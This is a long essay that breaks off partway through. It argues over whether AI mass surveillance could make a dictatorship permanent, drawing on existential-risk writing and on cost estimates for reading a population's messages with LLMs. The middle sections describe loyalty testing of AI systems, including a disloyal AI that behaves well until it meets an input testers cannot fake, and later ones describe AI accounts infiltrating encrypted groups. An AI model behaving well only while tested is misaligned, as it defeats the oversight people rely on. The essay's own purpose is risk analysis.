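# AI mass surveillance as a catastrophic risk and a route to permanent dictatorship

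## The claim that AI surveillance is a catastrophic risk

Mass surveillance is the monitoring of a whole population, or large groups within it, without suspicion of any particular person. States practised it long before computers, but the labour of opening letters, listening to tapes and writing reports limited how many people a secret police could follow closely. Artificial intelligence (AI) can do a growing share of this work. Human rights organisations have for years opposed using AI this way because it violates privacy and other rights. Some writers on global risks also argue that AI could let a totalitarian government stay in power indefinitely, and that AI mass surveillance should therefore be banned alongside AI weapons of mass destruction and AI that people cannot control.

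That further claim concerns the fate of humanity as a whole, and it leans on several terms that everyday speech uses loosely.

Totalitarian rule demands the complete subservience of the population and enforces it by terror, monitoring and an official ideology. The usual examples are the Soviet Union under Stalin, Nazi Germany and China under Mao. In *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) argues that these regimes needed only a small fraction of their brutality to keep power. They used the rest to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants of their rulers. In his view, this aim sets them apart from authoritarian governments, which can settle for obedience. Caplan adds in a footnote that authoritarian government has been quite durable and is arguably still the most common kind. The long life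 of a monarchy or military dictatorship is therefore weak evidence that totalitarian rule can last.

Stable totalitarianism is a totalitarian regime that lasts for many centuries or forever. It would be one form of lock-in, an event after which people can hardly change some important feature of the long-term future.

The gravest term is existential catastrophe, which the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defines in *The precipice* as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Besides extinction, Ord includes two outcomes in which people survive: a collapse from which nobody can rebuild civilisation, and an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation stands but is locked into a form with little or no value. His example of such a dystopia resembles Orwell's *1984*. A single totalitarian regime rules the whole world, with no foreign power left to threaten it, and its indoctrination, surveillance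 and enforcement are so thorough that even a handful of dissidents cannot find each other, let alone start an uprising. Ord reasons that if such a regime could keep itself going indefinitely, its arrival would have much in common with extinction, since only a narrow range of terrible futures would remain.

### The argument in five premises

The route from AI surveillance to a catastrophe of that kind has five steps:

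1. AI removes the limit on how many people a state can watch.
2. Watching on that scale stops organised opposition.
3. The other ways in which such regimes end can be closed as well.
4. A regime that nobody can remove is a loss comparable to extinction.
5. A ban on AI mass surveillance would lower the chance of such a regime.

The first premise is about cost and skill. States already had cameras and stored messages, but the premise also requires software that can search the daily lives of millions of people and pick out the few facts an official would want to know.

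The second premise is that knowledge about people gives control over them, which is a claim about how opposition works in practice. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on which problems to spend their careers on, says in its profile *Risks of stable totalitarianism* that physical and digital surveillance may make it nearly impossible to build a resistance movement. It also says that new technology could help people share information and resist.

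The claim that such a dictatorship would be permanent depends on the third premise. A state that watches its subjects perfectly can still lose a war, as Nazi Germany did, or pass to a successor who relaxes the system. Caplan thinks succession is the most important weakness. Without the third premise, the first two support only the conclusion that dictatorships would be harder for their subjects to overthrow.

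The fourth premise is a value judgement, and the fifth is a judgement about policy. The fifth is less obvious than it looks, because the governments most likely to build such a system may also be the least likely to obey a ban. 80,000 Hours recommends work on laws and norms that would make it harder to use AI for lasting totalitarian rule. But its concrete suggestions concern autonomous weapons and the monitoring of AI projects, so a ban on surveillance needs a separate argument.

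### Decades, centuries, or no end

Writers on this risk are not careful about how long a "permanent" dictatorship would last. 80,000 Hours describes stable totalitarianism in one passage as lasting many millennia or for ever, and in another as lasting "centuries or millennia". Three outcomes need separating: a dictatorship that lasts some decades longer than it otherwise would, one that lasts for centuries, and one that never ends.

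A few extra decades of dictatorship can be a catastrophe by any ordinary standard. The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for only four years and murdered about a quarter of the population. Caplan estimates that the twentieth century's totalitarian governments killed over 100 million civilians, and none of those governments lasted a century. A regime that held a large country for 300 years could repeat such killing many times, and about ten generations would spend their whole lives under it.

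Neither of these outcomes need be existential. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), which first defined the term, sorts risks by how many people they affect and whether those people can recover. An existential risk is one whose bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A Nazi-style Reich that lasted for a decade would not meet this definition. Bostrom calls it extremely horrible but "endurable" because humanity could eventually recover, though it could destroy a persecuted people. He also considers stifling eras such as the dark ages endurable, even if they cover the whole world, as long as they end.

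Suppose, for illustration, that humanity would otherwise have a million years ahead of it. A world regime that lasted 300 years would take up 0.03 per cent of that time, while a permanent one would take up all of it. A regime that lasted centuries rather than decades would multiply the suffering, but only a permanent or nearly permanent one would remove the future that Ord's definition is about.

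Even a regime that eventually falls can do irreversible damage first. Caplan points out that people in totalitarian states are afraid to pass on bad news, and that their rulers miss disasters others can see coming. Stalin, for example, ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. A world government with the same weakness might blunder into a pandemic or a war that ends civilisation. Ord calls something an existential risk factor if it raises the chance of an existential catastrophe without being one itself. A dictatorship lasting centuries could well be a risk factor, which gives people who care mainly about the far future a reason to fear it, though a weaker and less direct one than the five premises offer.

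A permanent dictatorship in one country would leave the rest of humanity with a future of its own. But 80,000 Hours suggests that totalitarianism may be most likely to shape the long term by becoming entrenched in one of today's most powerful countries, since such a state could oppress many people indefinitely and influence matters such as how space is governed. Whether such a regime would destroy most of humanity's potential, or only a large part of it, depends on how much the country comes to control.

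### Why permanent rule might be as bad as extinction

The fourth premise can be made fairly exact. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys ways of defining the term and favours something close to this: an existential catastrophe is an event that brings about the loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. Expected value is the average over possible futures, with each weighted by its probability. In simplified notation, a takeover T counts as an existential catastrophe if

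V₀ − V(T) > α × (V₀ − V(X)),

where V₀ is the expected value of the future before the takeover, V(T) is its expected value given the takeover, V(X) is its value if humanity goes extinct at once and painlessly, and α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests 90 per cent for α and thinks 50 per cent would also be reasonable.

In an example with invented numbers, the future is worth 100 as things stand, 0 after extinction, 10 under a regime that never ends, and 100 if the regime falls in reasonable time. If the chance that the regime is permanent is q, the expected loss from the takeover is 90q. With α at 50 per cent, the loss must exceed 50, so the takeover qualifies only if q is above about 56 per cent. With α at 90 per cent, it never qualifies, because the loss can't exceed 90. If life under the regime is so bad that a permanent one makes the future worth −100, the expected loss becomes 200q,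 and the takeover passes the 50 per cent test once q exceeds 25 per cent. The premise therefore depends on both how likely the regime is to be permanent and how bad life under it would be, and a high enough value for one can make up for some doubt about the other.

History supports pessimism about the quality of life under permanent totalitarianism. Caplan suggests that an eternity of it might be worse than extinction, and 80,000 Hours agrees that it could be. But a ruler who cannot be removed need not govern as Stalin did. In *Extreme power concentration*, a later profile for 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar (2025) considers the possibility that a secure ruler would have less reason to censor people or torture dissidents, and that AI might produce enough wealth to make almost everyone comfortable. She does not find this compelling, because even kind rulers might impose their present outlook without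 ever questioning it. She asks the reader to imagine the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians as permanent policy.

This reply is good, but it changes the argument by appealing to the loss of the ability to correct mistakes. Someone who judges the future by how happy its inhabitants are may not think that loss is comparable to extinction. The fourth premise is secure if the permanent regime is cruel, but if life under it is comfortable, the premise also depends on a belief about the worth of freedom or about how much better the future could have been.

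Some people reject the comparison because they do not think extinction is enormously bad. On certain "person-affecting" views, for example, it is unclear that the absence of future people is a great loss, since nobody exists to suffer it. Greaves notes that even people who hold such views are likely to count a totalitarian takeover as an existential catastrophe. Because a takeover has victims, accepting the fourth premise requires fewer ethical assumptions in this respect than accepting the usual case against extinction.

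Observers also cannot tell from watching a regime that it will never end. In a case Greaves calls "Secret lock-in", a dictatorship takes over the world, life becomes grim, and a resistance movement forms with reasonable hope of victory. AI has made the regime impossible to overthrow, but only its inner core knows this, and everyone else may go on hoping for the rest of human history. The opposite mistake is just as possible, because a regime that looks permanent may fall in its second generation. Observers can measure whether surveillance helps rulers survive another year or decade, but they always need theory to conclude that a regime will never end.

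### The rights camp and the safety camp

Two camps want governments to prohibit some uses of AI outright. The rights camp, made up of organisations and scholars, objects that these uses violate people's rights now. Amnesty International (2024) makes a typical version of this argument, which does not depend on how long any government lasts. When the Council of Europe was drafting its convention on AI, Amnesty demanded an explicit ban on practices it considers incompatible with human rights, including public facial recognition, social scoring (rating citizens by their behaviour) and predictive policing.

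The safety camp consists of groups and scholars whose main concern is that AI will cause mass death or that humans will lose control of the future. It includes 80,000 Hours, which ranks a takeover by AI systems that seek power for themselves as its top problem. A typical proposal from this camp is to create shared international institutions that would monitor where developers are building advanced AI and could shut down dangerous systems remotely. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that such institutions could themselves concentrate power.

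This camp does consider permanent dictatorship. The entry on *Existential risk* by Bloom, Pace and colleagues on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, gives human extinction and permanent global totalitarianism as its two examples of an existential outcome.

### From Caplan to the red lines

Surveillance was not always central to the idea. Caplan wrote on the blog Econlib (2005) that Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković had asked him for a chapter in a book whose other authors were mostly natural scientists writing about dangers such as asteroids and nuclear war. He asked whether totalitarian regimes had been short-lived by nature or by accident. If it was by accident, he argued, totalitarianism was among the most important catastrophes to prevent. But he worried about technologies that could solve the problem of succession, and thought better surveillance "unlikely to make totalitarianism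 last longer". Another chapter in the book, on nanotechnology, warned that a state which knew its people's every movement would have historically unprecedented power, and that misuse of this power on a global scale could be catastrophic.

The emphasis had changed by 2020, when Ord described a dystopia in which surveillance helps keep dissidents apart. 80,000 Hours published its first profile of the problem, by Hilton (2022), and later listed surveillance among the main technologies that could help a dictator entrench himself. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) tried to connect the study of existential risk with the harms of existing AI, including state surveillance, without assuming that human-level AI will be developed. Hadshar's 2025 profile widened the subject from totalitarian states to any small group that might use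 AI to take control, and rated it among the world's most pressing problems, whereas the earlier profile had given stable totalitarianism a lower priority.

Rights advocates had meanwhile been calling separately for red lines, meaning outright bans whatever the benefits. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Red Line Challenge* traces these calls to 2019, when Michelle Bachelet, then the United Nations' human rights chief, urged a ban on AI systems that don't comply with human rights law. In January 2021, the network European Digital Rights and 61 other groups asked the European Union to ban biometric mass surveillance, the tracking of people by their faces or other bodily features, according to EPIC (2021), one of the signatories.

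The two lines of thought now appear in the same documents. The Global Call for AI Red Lines of September 2025 includes mass surveillance and AI control of nuclear weapons among its examples of uses to prohibit. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay on the dangers of powerful AI. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he drew absolute red lines against domestic mass surveillance and propaganda. His prohibition applies to democracies as well as their autocratic rivals.

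## How AI could make a dictatorship permanent

The third premise is that a state could prevent everything else that has ended totalitarian regimes, including causes that have little to do with watching its own people. Caplan's account of how those regimes ended shows what a government would have to prevent to stay in power permanently.

### How totalitarian governments have ended

Foreign armies ended several totalitarian regimes. 80,000 Hours lists Nazi Germany, Mussolini's Italy, imperial Japan and the Khmer Rouge among those that lost wars. Others softened after a leader died. Caplan, in his Econlib summary of his chapter, points to the Soviet Union, which killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death, and to China, where Deng Xiaoping let people resume relatively normal lives after Mao's. The Soviet Communist Party stayed in power for almost four decades after Stalin, and the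 Chinese party still governs, so succession can end totalitarian rule without ending the dictatorship. Internal resistance is the remaining way such regimes end.

A regime that chooses its own leaders can still end up with reformers, partly because, as Caplan explains, closet sceptics can climb a party hierarchy by keeping quiet. In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary Part 6*, a reader adds that a dictator who fights his way to the top removes everyone who was nearly as ruthless as he was, leaving milder people to succeed him. The reader suggested that a family dynasty might escape this, which would explain North Korea, where the Kims have ruled since 1948. Another participant questioned whether dynasties really select for effective brutality, and one surviving dynasty is too little evidence to settle the question.

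Freer countries endanger a totalitarian regime even when they don't attack it. A regime that cuts itself off falls behind in technology, and one that keeps up has to let some of its elite see how people live abroad. Caplan thinks this demoralises the officials from whom the next leader will come, as it did in the Soviet Union when party members noticed that people elsewhere were richer and happier. This is why he worries about technology. In a passage he later quoted on Econlib, he imagines a regime that uses genetic tests to keep people inclined to critical thinking out of the party, or breeds loyal citizens, until a hidden sceptic has almost no chance of reaching the top.

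Caplan may overrate the importance of leaders' deaths. An analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years, because most dictators seem to lose office for other reasons before they die of old age. This illustrates that removing one threat to a regime may do little to prolong it. But the figure is an average over all kinds of dictators, so it is weak evidence about the rare totalitarian state that has already survived coups and wars.

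A regime's hazard rate is the chance that it falls in a given year, if it has survived until then. When the separate causes are small and independent, their rates roughly add up:

h = h(war) + h(revolt) + h(succession)

If a regime's yearly risk of collapse, h, stays constant, the regime lasts 1/h years on average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that war contributes 0.5 per cent a year, revolt 1 per cent and succession 1.5 per cent. The total risk is then 3 per cent a year, and the average regime lasts about 33 years. Eliminating revolt raises that to 50 years, and eliminating succession problems as well raises it to 200. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the total risk from all causes has to stay below about one in 1.4 million per year. To be permanent rather than just long-lived, a regime has to deal with every cause of collapse, including causes nobody has thought of yet.

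### Storing a ruler's goals

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) is the most thorough attempt to show that AI could make a dictatorship permanent. They assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They also assume, and partly argue, that developers can solve the alignment problem, which is how to build AI systems that reliably pursue the goals their makers intend. The last part of their argument concerns an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance. Under these conditions, they argue, lasting control is feasible. They say little about how likely it is, and they allow that almost nobody might want to create an institution whose goal they could not later change.

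Their main concern is value lock-in, an event that reduces the many values powerful actors might come to hold to a much smaller set, and makes them very unlikely to adopt any others. The three researchers apply the term to periods of at least millions of years, so evidence that a dictatorship might last for 200 years would not establish permanence in their sense.

The first step is to preserve the dictatorship's goals. Rulers can leave written instructions, but writing records only a small part of what a person thinks. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma created by new technology. An AI system could talk at length with its makers about how to interpret a goal in many awkward cases, then answer questions on their behalf after their deaths. If someone learned to simulate a whole human brain, a simulation of the ruler could answer those questions instead.

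Engineers know how to prevent stored data from decaying. Suppose each copy of a piece of information is independently corrupted with probability p. If the system keeps three copies and uses the majority version, it fails with a probability of about 3p², which is three in a million when p is one in a thousand. With five copies, the probability is about one in a hundred million. More efficient codes reach arbitrarily low error rates while increasing storage by a small constant factor. Computation can be protected in the same way, by having several machines perform each step and passing on the most common result. A calculation of w operations then takes a number of operations proportional to w log w, which is practical even when w is enormous.

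The calculation holds only if errors affect each copy independently. A meteor that hits a computer corrupts every copy stored on it. Keeping copies in many distant places and replacing any that are lost solves this problem, since only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate campaign could then destroy them all.

Natural catastrophes on that scale are rare. Finnveden and colleagues cite Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a one in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century. If that rate held constant, the average wait would be about a million years. They expect a civilisation run by AI to face a lower risk. Asteroids and volcanic eruptions do most of their global damage by blocking sunlight, but machines could run on nuclear power until the sunlight returned, and a biological pandemic would not infect them.

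The three researchers call this part of the case solid, and it is, because it extends methods already in use. But it secures only a faithful record of the ruler's goals. Successors might not follow that record, since many past rulers left clear instructions that their successors ignored.

### Replacing soldiers and officials

Every dictator so far has depended on other people to carry out orders. Finnveden and colleagues divide rebellions into two kinds. In the first, the army or the security forces launched the coup, or stood aside when they could have stopped it. In the second, the rebels were strong enough to defeat even forces that stayed loyal. Replacing soldiers, police and administrators with AI systems that shared the regime's goal would prevent the first kind, because nobody in those posts could change sides. A large enough gap in power between the regime and the population would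 prevent the second. 80,000 Hours points out that military leaders have sometimes resisted orders they thought tyrannical, a check that autonomous weapons would weaken.

An AI system that controlled the army and the police could also go on pursuing a ruler's goals after his death, so his survival would no longer be necessary. Rulers have long hoped to avoid dying, and 80,000 Hours retells several cases from William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. Chinese emperors experimented with immortality elixirs, some of them probably poisonous. Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan spent millions of state dollars on life extension, which reportedly produced a yogurt drink. Kim Il-Sung received blood transfusions from young Koreans.

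All of this fails if the AI systems don't obey. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that alignment is unsolved and may be very difficult, but they argue that a regime seeking lock-in faces an easier version of the problem. Roughly human-level AI would be enough for it. If it were already dominant, it could also ban everyone else's AI and then use methods too slow and expensive for a company in a competitive market. Its AI systems would not need to copy its values exactly, because a ruler might reasonably prefer an AI with mostly similar values to a long line of human heirs.

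They add that if alignment does fail, the result would probably be a world ruled by misaligned AI, not a return to ordinary human politics. Even if that is right, it doesn't support the claim about dictatorship, because the dictator would lose power too. They also leave out a middle case that seems at least as plausible, in which AI systems are obedient enough to protect a ruling family for a century but not nearly reliable enough to do so for a million years. Partial success at alignment would then make dictatorships last longer without making them permanent.

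### Preventing drift

Even an obedient AI system might change over time. Error correction guards against accidental changes to stored data, but not against changes that result from the system working properly. An AI that runs a country has to learn new facts and adjust its behavior, and if its goals are mixed up with the rest of its knowledge, as human values seem to be, some of that learning may alter them. The meaning of a goal can also shift when the concepts that define it change. For example, an AI ordered to protect "the nation" needs a concept of what a nation is, and that concept may change over 500 years.

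Finnveden and colleagues propose several countermeasures. The regime could frequently reset its AI systems to an earlier, thoroughly tested state. In hard cases, it could start a fresh copy of the original AI, tell it only what it needed to know, and ask for a judgement. It could also give many such copies the evidence in different orders and follow the majority. Resets would ruin work that needs long experience. An AI working as an engineer, for example, might have to think about a design for months. Copies that had spent much less time on the subject could then check every new design before anyone used it, and other systems could regularly re-test the engineer's loyalty.

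A disloyal system might pass every test by behaving well until it saw something the testers could not fake, and only then betraying the regime. The standard example is the pair of prime factors of a very large number, which are easy to check but extremely hard to find. The proposed safeguards are to supervise any system when it receives such an input, and to inspect systems' internal workings for signs of disloyalty. Inspection depends on how well people or other AI systems can learn to interpret those workings. The three researchers think it more likely than not that a regime willing to commit the resources could achieve a high degree of transparency.

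Majority voting is weaker protection here than it is for stored data. It removes random errors, but copies of one AI system have the same design, so an argument that persuades one may persuade them all. Finnveden and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest increasingly drastic remedies. The regime could train simple AI systems to recognise troublesome ideas and keep everyone away from them, or it could forbid philosophy. As a last resort, it could halt technological progress and social change altogether to prevent new situations from arising.

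They are especially confident that a civilisation could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, because this is compatible with complete stagnation. They are less sure about longer periods, which would require space travel. Leaving aside aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society stable for a trillion years is possible, and they put the probability at no less than 20 per cent. They admit they cannot identify and exclude every source of drift. Nobody seems to have found a decisive objection to permanent stability or shown that the precautions would work over such spans.

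A ruling group might also secure power permanently while remaining free to change its values. A commenter in a forum discussion titled *Could a permanent global totalitarian state ever be...* observed that China's Communist Party has kept power through major changes of policy, from Mao's central control of the economy to Deng's liberalisation and Xi's nationalism. *AGI and Lock-in* similarly describes an institution that could be stable against everything except the decisions of certain people. Its subjects could not remove it but could hope that it would improve, which makes this outcome somewhat less bleak than a machine that enforces one man's wishes unchanged.

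### Dominance, and what could upset it

The final step is to stop anyone else from overthrowing the institution. Finnveden and colleagues argue that it could keep its lead over its human subjects and disloyal AI systems indefinitely, because it could manufacture enough loyal AI systems to far outnumber both combined. It would have to stop other people from building weapons of mass destruction or an institution of similar strength, and from escaping into space to start again elsewhere.

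Inventions have repeatedly changed who holds power and what people believe, which gives some reason to doubt that a dictatorship could be permanent. Agriculture favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism to spread. Finnveden and colleagues reply that such inventions matter when the contenders are fairly evenly matched. A government with overwhelming forces and unlimited loyal workers could adopt a new technology before a weak group could exploit it. It might also survive until there were no major technologies left to invent. The reply is persuasive for inventions like muskets and printing presses. Finnveden and colleagues are less certain about computer security. A very centralised world might be exposed to an attack that a more divided one would survive, because keeping copies of a system in many places offers little protection if they all share the same flaw.

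A more immediate objection is that a regime's opponents will have AI too. It would help them share information and might find holes in the regime's defences. *AGI and Lock-in* answers this mostly by assuming an institution that already controls most of the world's AI and can prohibit anything better than its own. Whether opponents could win therefore depends on what happens before anyone becomes that dominant.

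The literature is divided on whether one AI power would suddenly outgrow all others. The economist Robin Hanson doubts it in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, published on Overcoming Bias. He adds that even a ruler of the whole Earth would face competition from alien civilisations in roughly a billion years, so no regime would literally last forever. But a regime that lasted a billion years would be permanent for any human purpose. His doubt about sudden dominance is more serious, because the whole final step depends on one power achieving it.

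Holden Karnofsky suggests in *Weak point in "most important century"* that whoever first automates scientific research could turn a head start of a few months into an advantage equivalent to several centuries. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) write that worldwide research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the total thinking done by AI grows more than 500 times as fast as the total done by people. They expect this to produce a century of technological progress within a decade, and they count AI-enabled autocracy among the dangers that would arrive in that period. To illustrate how this would reduce the time for deliberation, they imagine the twentieth century at ten times its actual speed, with the Cuban missile crisis over in 31 hours. Very fast progress makes a small initial lead more dangerous, though it does not guarantee that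 one government will dominate, because several might accelerate together.

A regime does not need all the tools for permanent rule on the day it takes power. Finnveden and colleagues describe a gradual route in which a dominant group invests enough to be secure for a few decades, uses that time to develop methods that extend its expected life to a few centuries, and so on. *Better Futures*, a 2025 essay series from the research organisation Forethought, discusses the same idea under the heading "Lock-in escape velocity".

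Under the invented numbers from earlier, a regime with a constant 3 per cent risk of falling each year has practically no chance of lasting a thousand years. If the risk instead starts at 3 per cent and halves every 50 years, the yearly risks add up to a finite total, so the regime has about an 11 per cent chance of never falling. Past dictatorships provide no direct evidence on whether any government could keep halving its risk.

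MacAskill develops the case in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, part of the same series. He is not confident that events of this kind will happen. But he expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely possible outcomes are spread, to fall by about a third this century, mostly from causes other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI. This estimate is a personal judgement and covers every kind of lasting influence, including good ones. His summary of the essay, Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, adds a route to fixed values that *AGI and Lock-in* does not depend on. People may learn to modify their own beliefs and preferences, and a political extremist could then choose to make his loyalty to his party irrevocable. If a ruling elite did this to itself and its heirs, it would no longer contain the closet sceptics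 whom Caplan regards as the weak point of such regimes.

### Several autocracies at once

World domination is hard to achieve, so some writers have asked whether a dictatorship could become permanent without it. An article from the Institute of Economic Affairs quotes Orwell's wartime fear of a world split between two or three huge states, none able to defeat the others, whose rulers could make two and two equal five. An essay from the Mises Institute goes further, arguing that the endless cold war in *1984* is key to how each of the three powers imposes totalitarian rule on its own people. 80,000 Hours describes a modern version in which a large country entrenches its regime with AI, which it could buy, copy or steal rather than invent.

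The idea somewhat weakens Caplan's account. If every powerful state were an autocracy, officials who travelled abroad would find nothing to envy. Even if free countries survived, AI might help a regime keep up with them without exposing its future leaders to them. The regime could have AI systems study foreign science and then reset the systems, so those leaders would not need to go abroad.

War is harder to remove than other threats to a dictatorship. Karnofsky lists the reasons why no ruler has stopped a society from changing: ageing and death, generational turnover, governments' limited control over what their subjects do, natural disasters, and many governments' wish to improve things. He thinks advanced technology could greatly weaken all of these, but he makes an exception for competition between societies, because two governments with superb technology can still attack each other.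 Caplan doubts Orwell's scenario for a similar reason. In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Part 6*, he calls the superstates' unspoken agreement not to use their atomic bombs probably its "least plausible feature".

Small risks accumulate over long periods. If a war has a 0.1 per cent chance of destroying a regime each year, the regime has a 37 per cent chance of surviving a thousand years and about a one in 22,000 chance of surviving ten thousand.

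Karnofsky suggests the danger might pass if the great powers divided up the galaxy and bound themselves to respect the borders, or if settlements in space proved much easier to defend than to attack. If neither happened, he expects competition to favour the most aggressive and hardest-working societies. The future would then be predictable in outline, but no particular ruler could be sure their wishes would last. Finnveden and colleagues propose a way to enforce a settlement, in which rivals jointly design AI systems that embody a compromise and give them the military power to uphold it. This might work, but if no member state could defeat the AI systems, they would themselves be the dominant institution, with the rival governments subordinate to them and under their protection.

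Competition would also rule out the measures that make permanence seem most plausible. A regime with armed rivals can't halt technological progress to protect its values from drift, or rely on slow, heavily supervised AI if a neighbour's faster systems would win a war. So several rival autocracies might each last a very long time, perhaps centuries, which would be terrible for the people inside them. The argument that each could last for ever works only if they first find a way to make peace between them permanent. Caplan's estimate of 5 per cent is for a single world government, so it doesn't apply to this case.

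### What surveillance contributes

Surveillance most directly helps a dictatorship prevent revolt. A government that can find organisers early may prevent a movement from forming, and one that watches its own officers and officials may discover a coup in time to stop it. Surveillance can also detect potential rivals, such as people running a hidden weapons laboratory or an unauthorised AI project. But detection is only part of defence, since a government that sees a foreign army of equal strength approaching still has to fight it.

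Surveillance does much less to control succession. Secret files may help a party screen out heirs with suspect associates, and good enough monitoring might catch a secret sceptic who had confided in someone. But a surveillance system works for whoever holds office. When Gorbachev took over the Soviet Union, he also took over its secret police and their files, and he was still free to abandon his predecessors' policies. A ruler who wants to bind a successor needs one of the other tools, such as AI systems that refuse to serve anyone with different aims.

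Surveillance alone therefore would not make a dictatorship permanent. Under the invented rates used earlier, even perfect protection against revolt extends the average regime only from 33 years to 50, though the extra years would be a grave matter for anyone who lived through them.

Finnveden and colleagues consider an extreme arrangement in which one loyal AGI constantly watches each person, though whether this is necessary depends on who is being watched. They note that in 2022 about $10 an hour would rent computing power roughly equal to or greater than a human brain's. That comes to about $88,000 per person per year, or some $700 trillion for eight billion people, which is several times the world's annual output. They also report that the price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. After one more decade at those rates, the cost per person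 would be between about $290 and $15,000 a year, which a rich automated economy might well be able to afford.

Finnveden and colleagues think such a regime would probably not need to control what people think or say. Human dictators censor ideas because ideas can turn soldiers and officials against them. If loyal AI systems ran the army and the economy, the population could think and say almost anything without endangering the government. The regime would still need to monitor access to very destructive weapons, superior AI and space travel. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that preventing worldwide destruction might itself require extensive surveillance, so this more limited monitoring could still intrude on many lives, even though it would look for dangerous capabilities rather than dissent.

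Mass surveillance of political opinion matters most to a government that still depends on people. As AI replaces more of its soldiers and workers, the government has less need to know what its subjects think. A state that had reached the final stage described in *AGI and Lock-in* could therefore obey a ban on political surveillance and remain impossible to overthrow, which weakens the case for basing such a ban on the fear of permanent rule.

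The case for a ban is stronger in the years before that stage. A ruler who is still installing AI in the army and the ministries can fall to a mutiny or a general strike, and surveillance could help him survive long enough to finish. In the gradual example, a regime's hazard rate starts at 3 per cent and halves every 50 years. Suppose surveillance removes the part of that risk that comes from revolt, so that the rate starts at 2 per cent. The chance of never falling then rises from about 11 per cent to about 24 per cent. The numbers are invented, but the effect occurs in any model of this kind, because early protection helps the regime reach a safer period. It makes permanent rule more likely only if something else keeps reducing the risks from war and succession.

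A ban on surveillance would not affect those other developments. Writers who worry about lock-in tend to propose broader measures. MacAskill and Moorhouse want to spread data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and to keep the most advanced AI available to many parties, which would make it harder for anyone to become dominant. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* lists preventing autocracy after AGI as a separate goal, alongside slowing the rapid growth of AI capabilities and making commitments explicitly temporary. A surveillance ban could be part of such a programme, but how much it helped would depend on how well surveillance protects rulers who still need human soldiers, officials and workers.

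## What surveillance gives a ruler and where it fails

Before computers could analyse text, close surveillance took an enormous workforce. The East German secret police, the Stasi, had more than 91,000 full-time employees by 1988, according to BStU, the German agency that kept its files. It also had 189,000 unofficial collaborators, or informers. East Germany had about 16.7 million inhabitants, so there was one employee for roughly every 180 people, and one employee or informer for every 60. At the same ratios, a country of a billion people would need about 5.5 million employees and 11 million informers. Fewer would be needed for domestic surveillance alone, since some of the Stasi's people guarded buildings or spied abroad.

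### The price of reading everyone's messages

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can now do much of the reading. Such models process text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. If each of a billion people sends and receives 10,000 tokens a day, or roughly 7,500 words, the total is 10 trillion tokens. At $0.10 per million tokens, a model could read all of it for $1 million a day. At 250 words a minute, human readers would need 500 million hours to read one day's text, which would take more than 60 million people working eight-hour days.

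Real prices are close to that round figure. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, charges $0.15 per million input tokens for its V4.1 Flash model outside peak hours and twice that at peak, according to Yotta Labs' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026). At the off-peak price, the reading would cost $1.5 million a day, or about 55 cents per person per year. Having the model also write a 100-token verdict on each person every day, at $0.60 per million output tokens, would add only $60,000 a day. Doubleword, a company that runs AI models for customers, offers a slightly older DeepSeek model at $0.05 per million input tokens to anyone willing to wait 24 hours, which would cut the cost of the reading to $500,000 a day.

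These calculations assume that the government already has the messages. Storing 10 trillion tokens of text would take only a couple of large hard drives, though recordings of calls and video take up thousands of times more space. Getting the messages is harder. A government can order companies to hand over what they hold, but strong encryption prevents even the companies from reading many messages, and people can still talk in a park without their phones.

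AI may help with access as well. In *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (2026), the journalist James Ball imagines hundreds of AI-run accounts that build up a posting history over several months and then join the encrypted chat groups where protesters organise. Encryption doesn't hide messages from members of the group, so AI would be doing the work of informers as well as reading the messages. Ball helped report Edward Snowden's leaks about America's National Security Agency, which collected far more data than it could analyse. The agency spent billions of dollars, but the only result it could show Congress was catching one $8,500 donation to the Somali group al-Shabab. Ball argues that language models remove the bottleneck in analysis.

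A state still needs people to act on what its surveillance finds. Lian's *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Journal of Democracy, October 2026) argues that observing people is not enough to enforce rules on them. For example, Liu's *Old Regime, New Tech* (2021) found that the technology in China's pandemic apps was not especially advanced and that the state still relied on immense manpower to control the population. AI has come close to removing the limit on how much text a state can read, but the first premise is less secure for conversations the state cannot record.

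### Hidden discontent and sudden revolt

The second premise is that watching people on this scale stops organised opposition. One reason to believe this comes from the economist Timur Kuran, who tried in 1991 to explain why the revolutions in eastern Europe had surprised almost everyone. Kuran argued that people who hate a government will pretend to support it while opposition looks dangerous. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be protesting before they will join. The government can see who protests but can't see people's thresholds.

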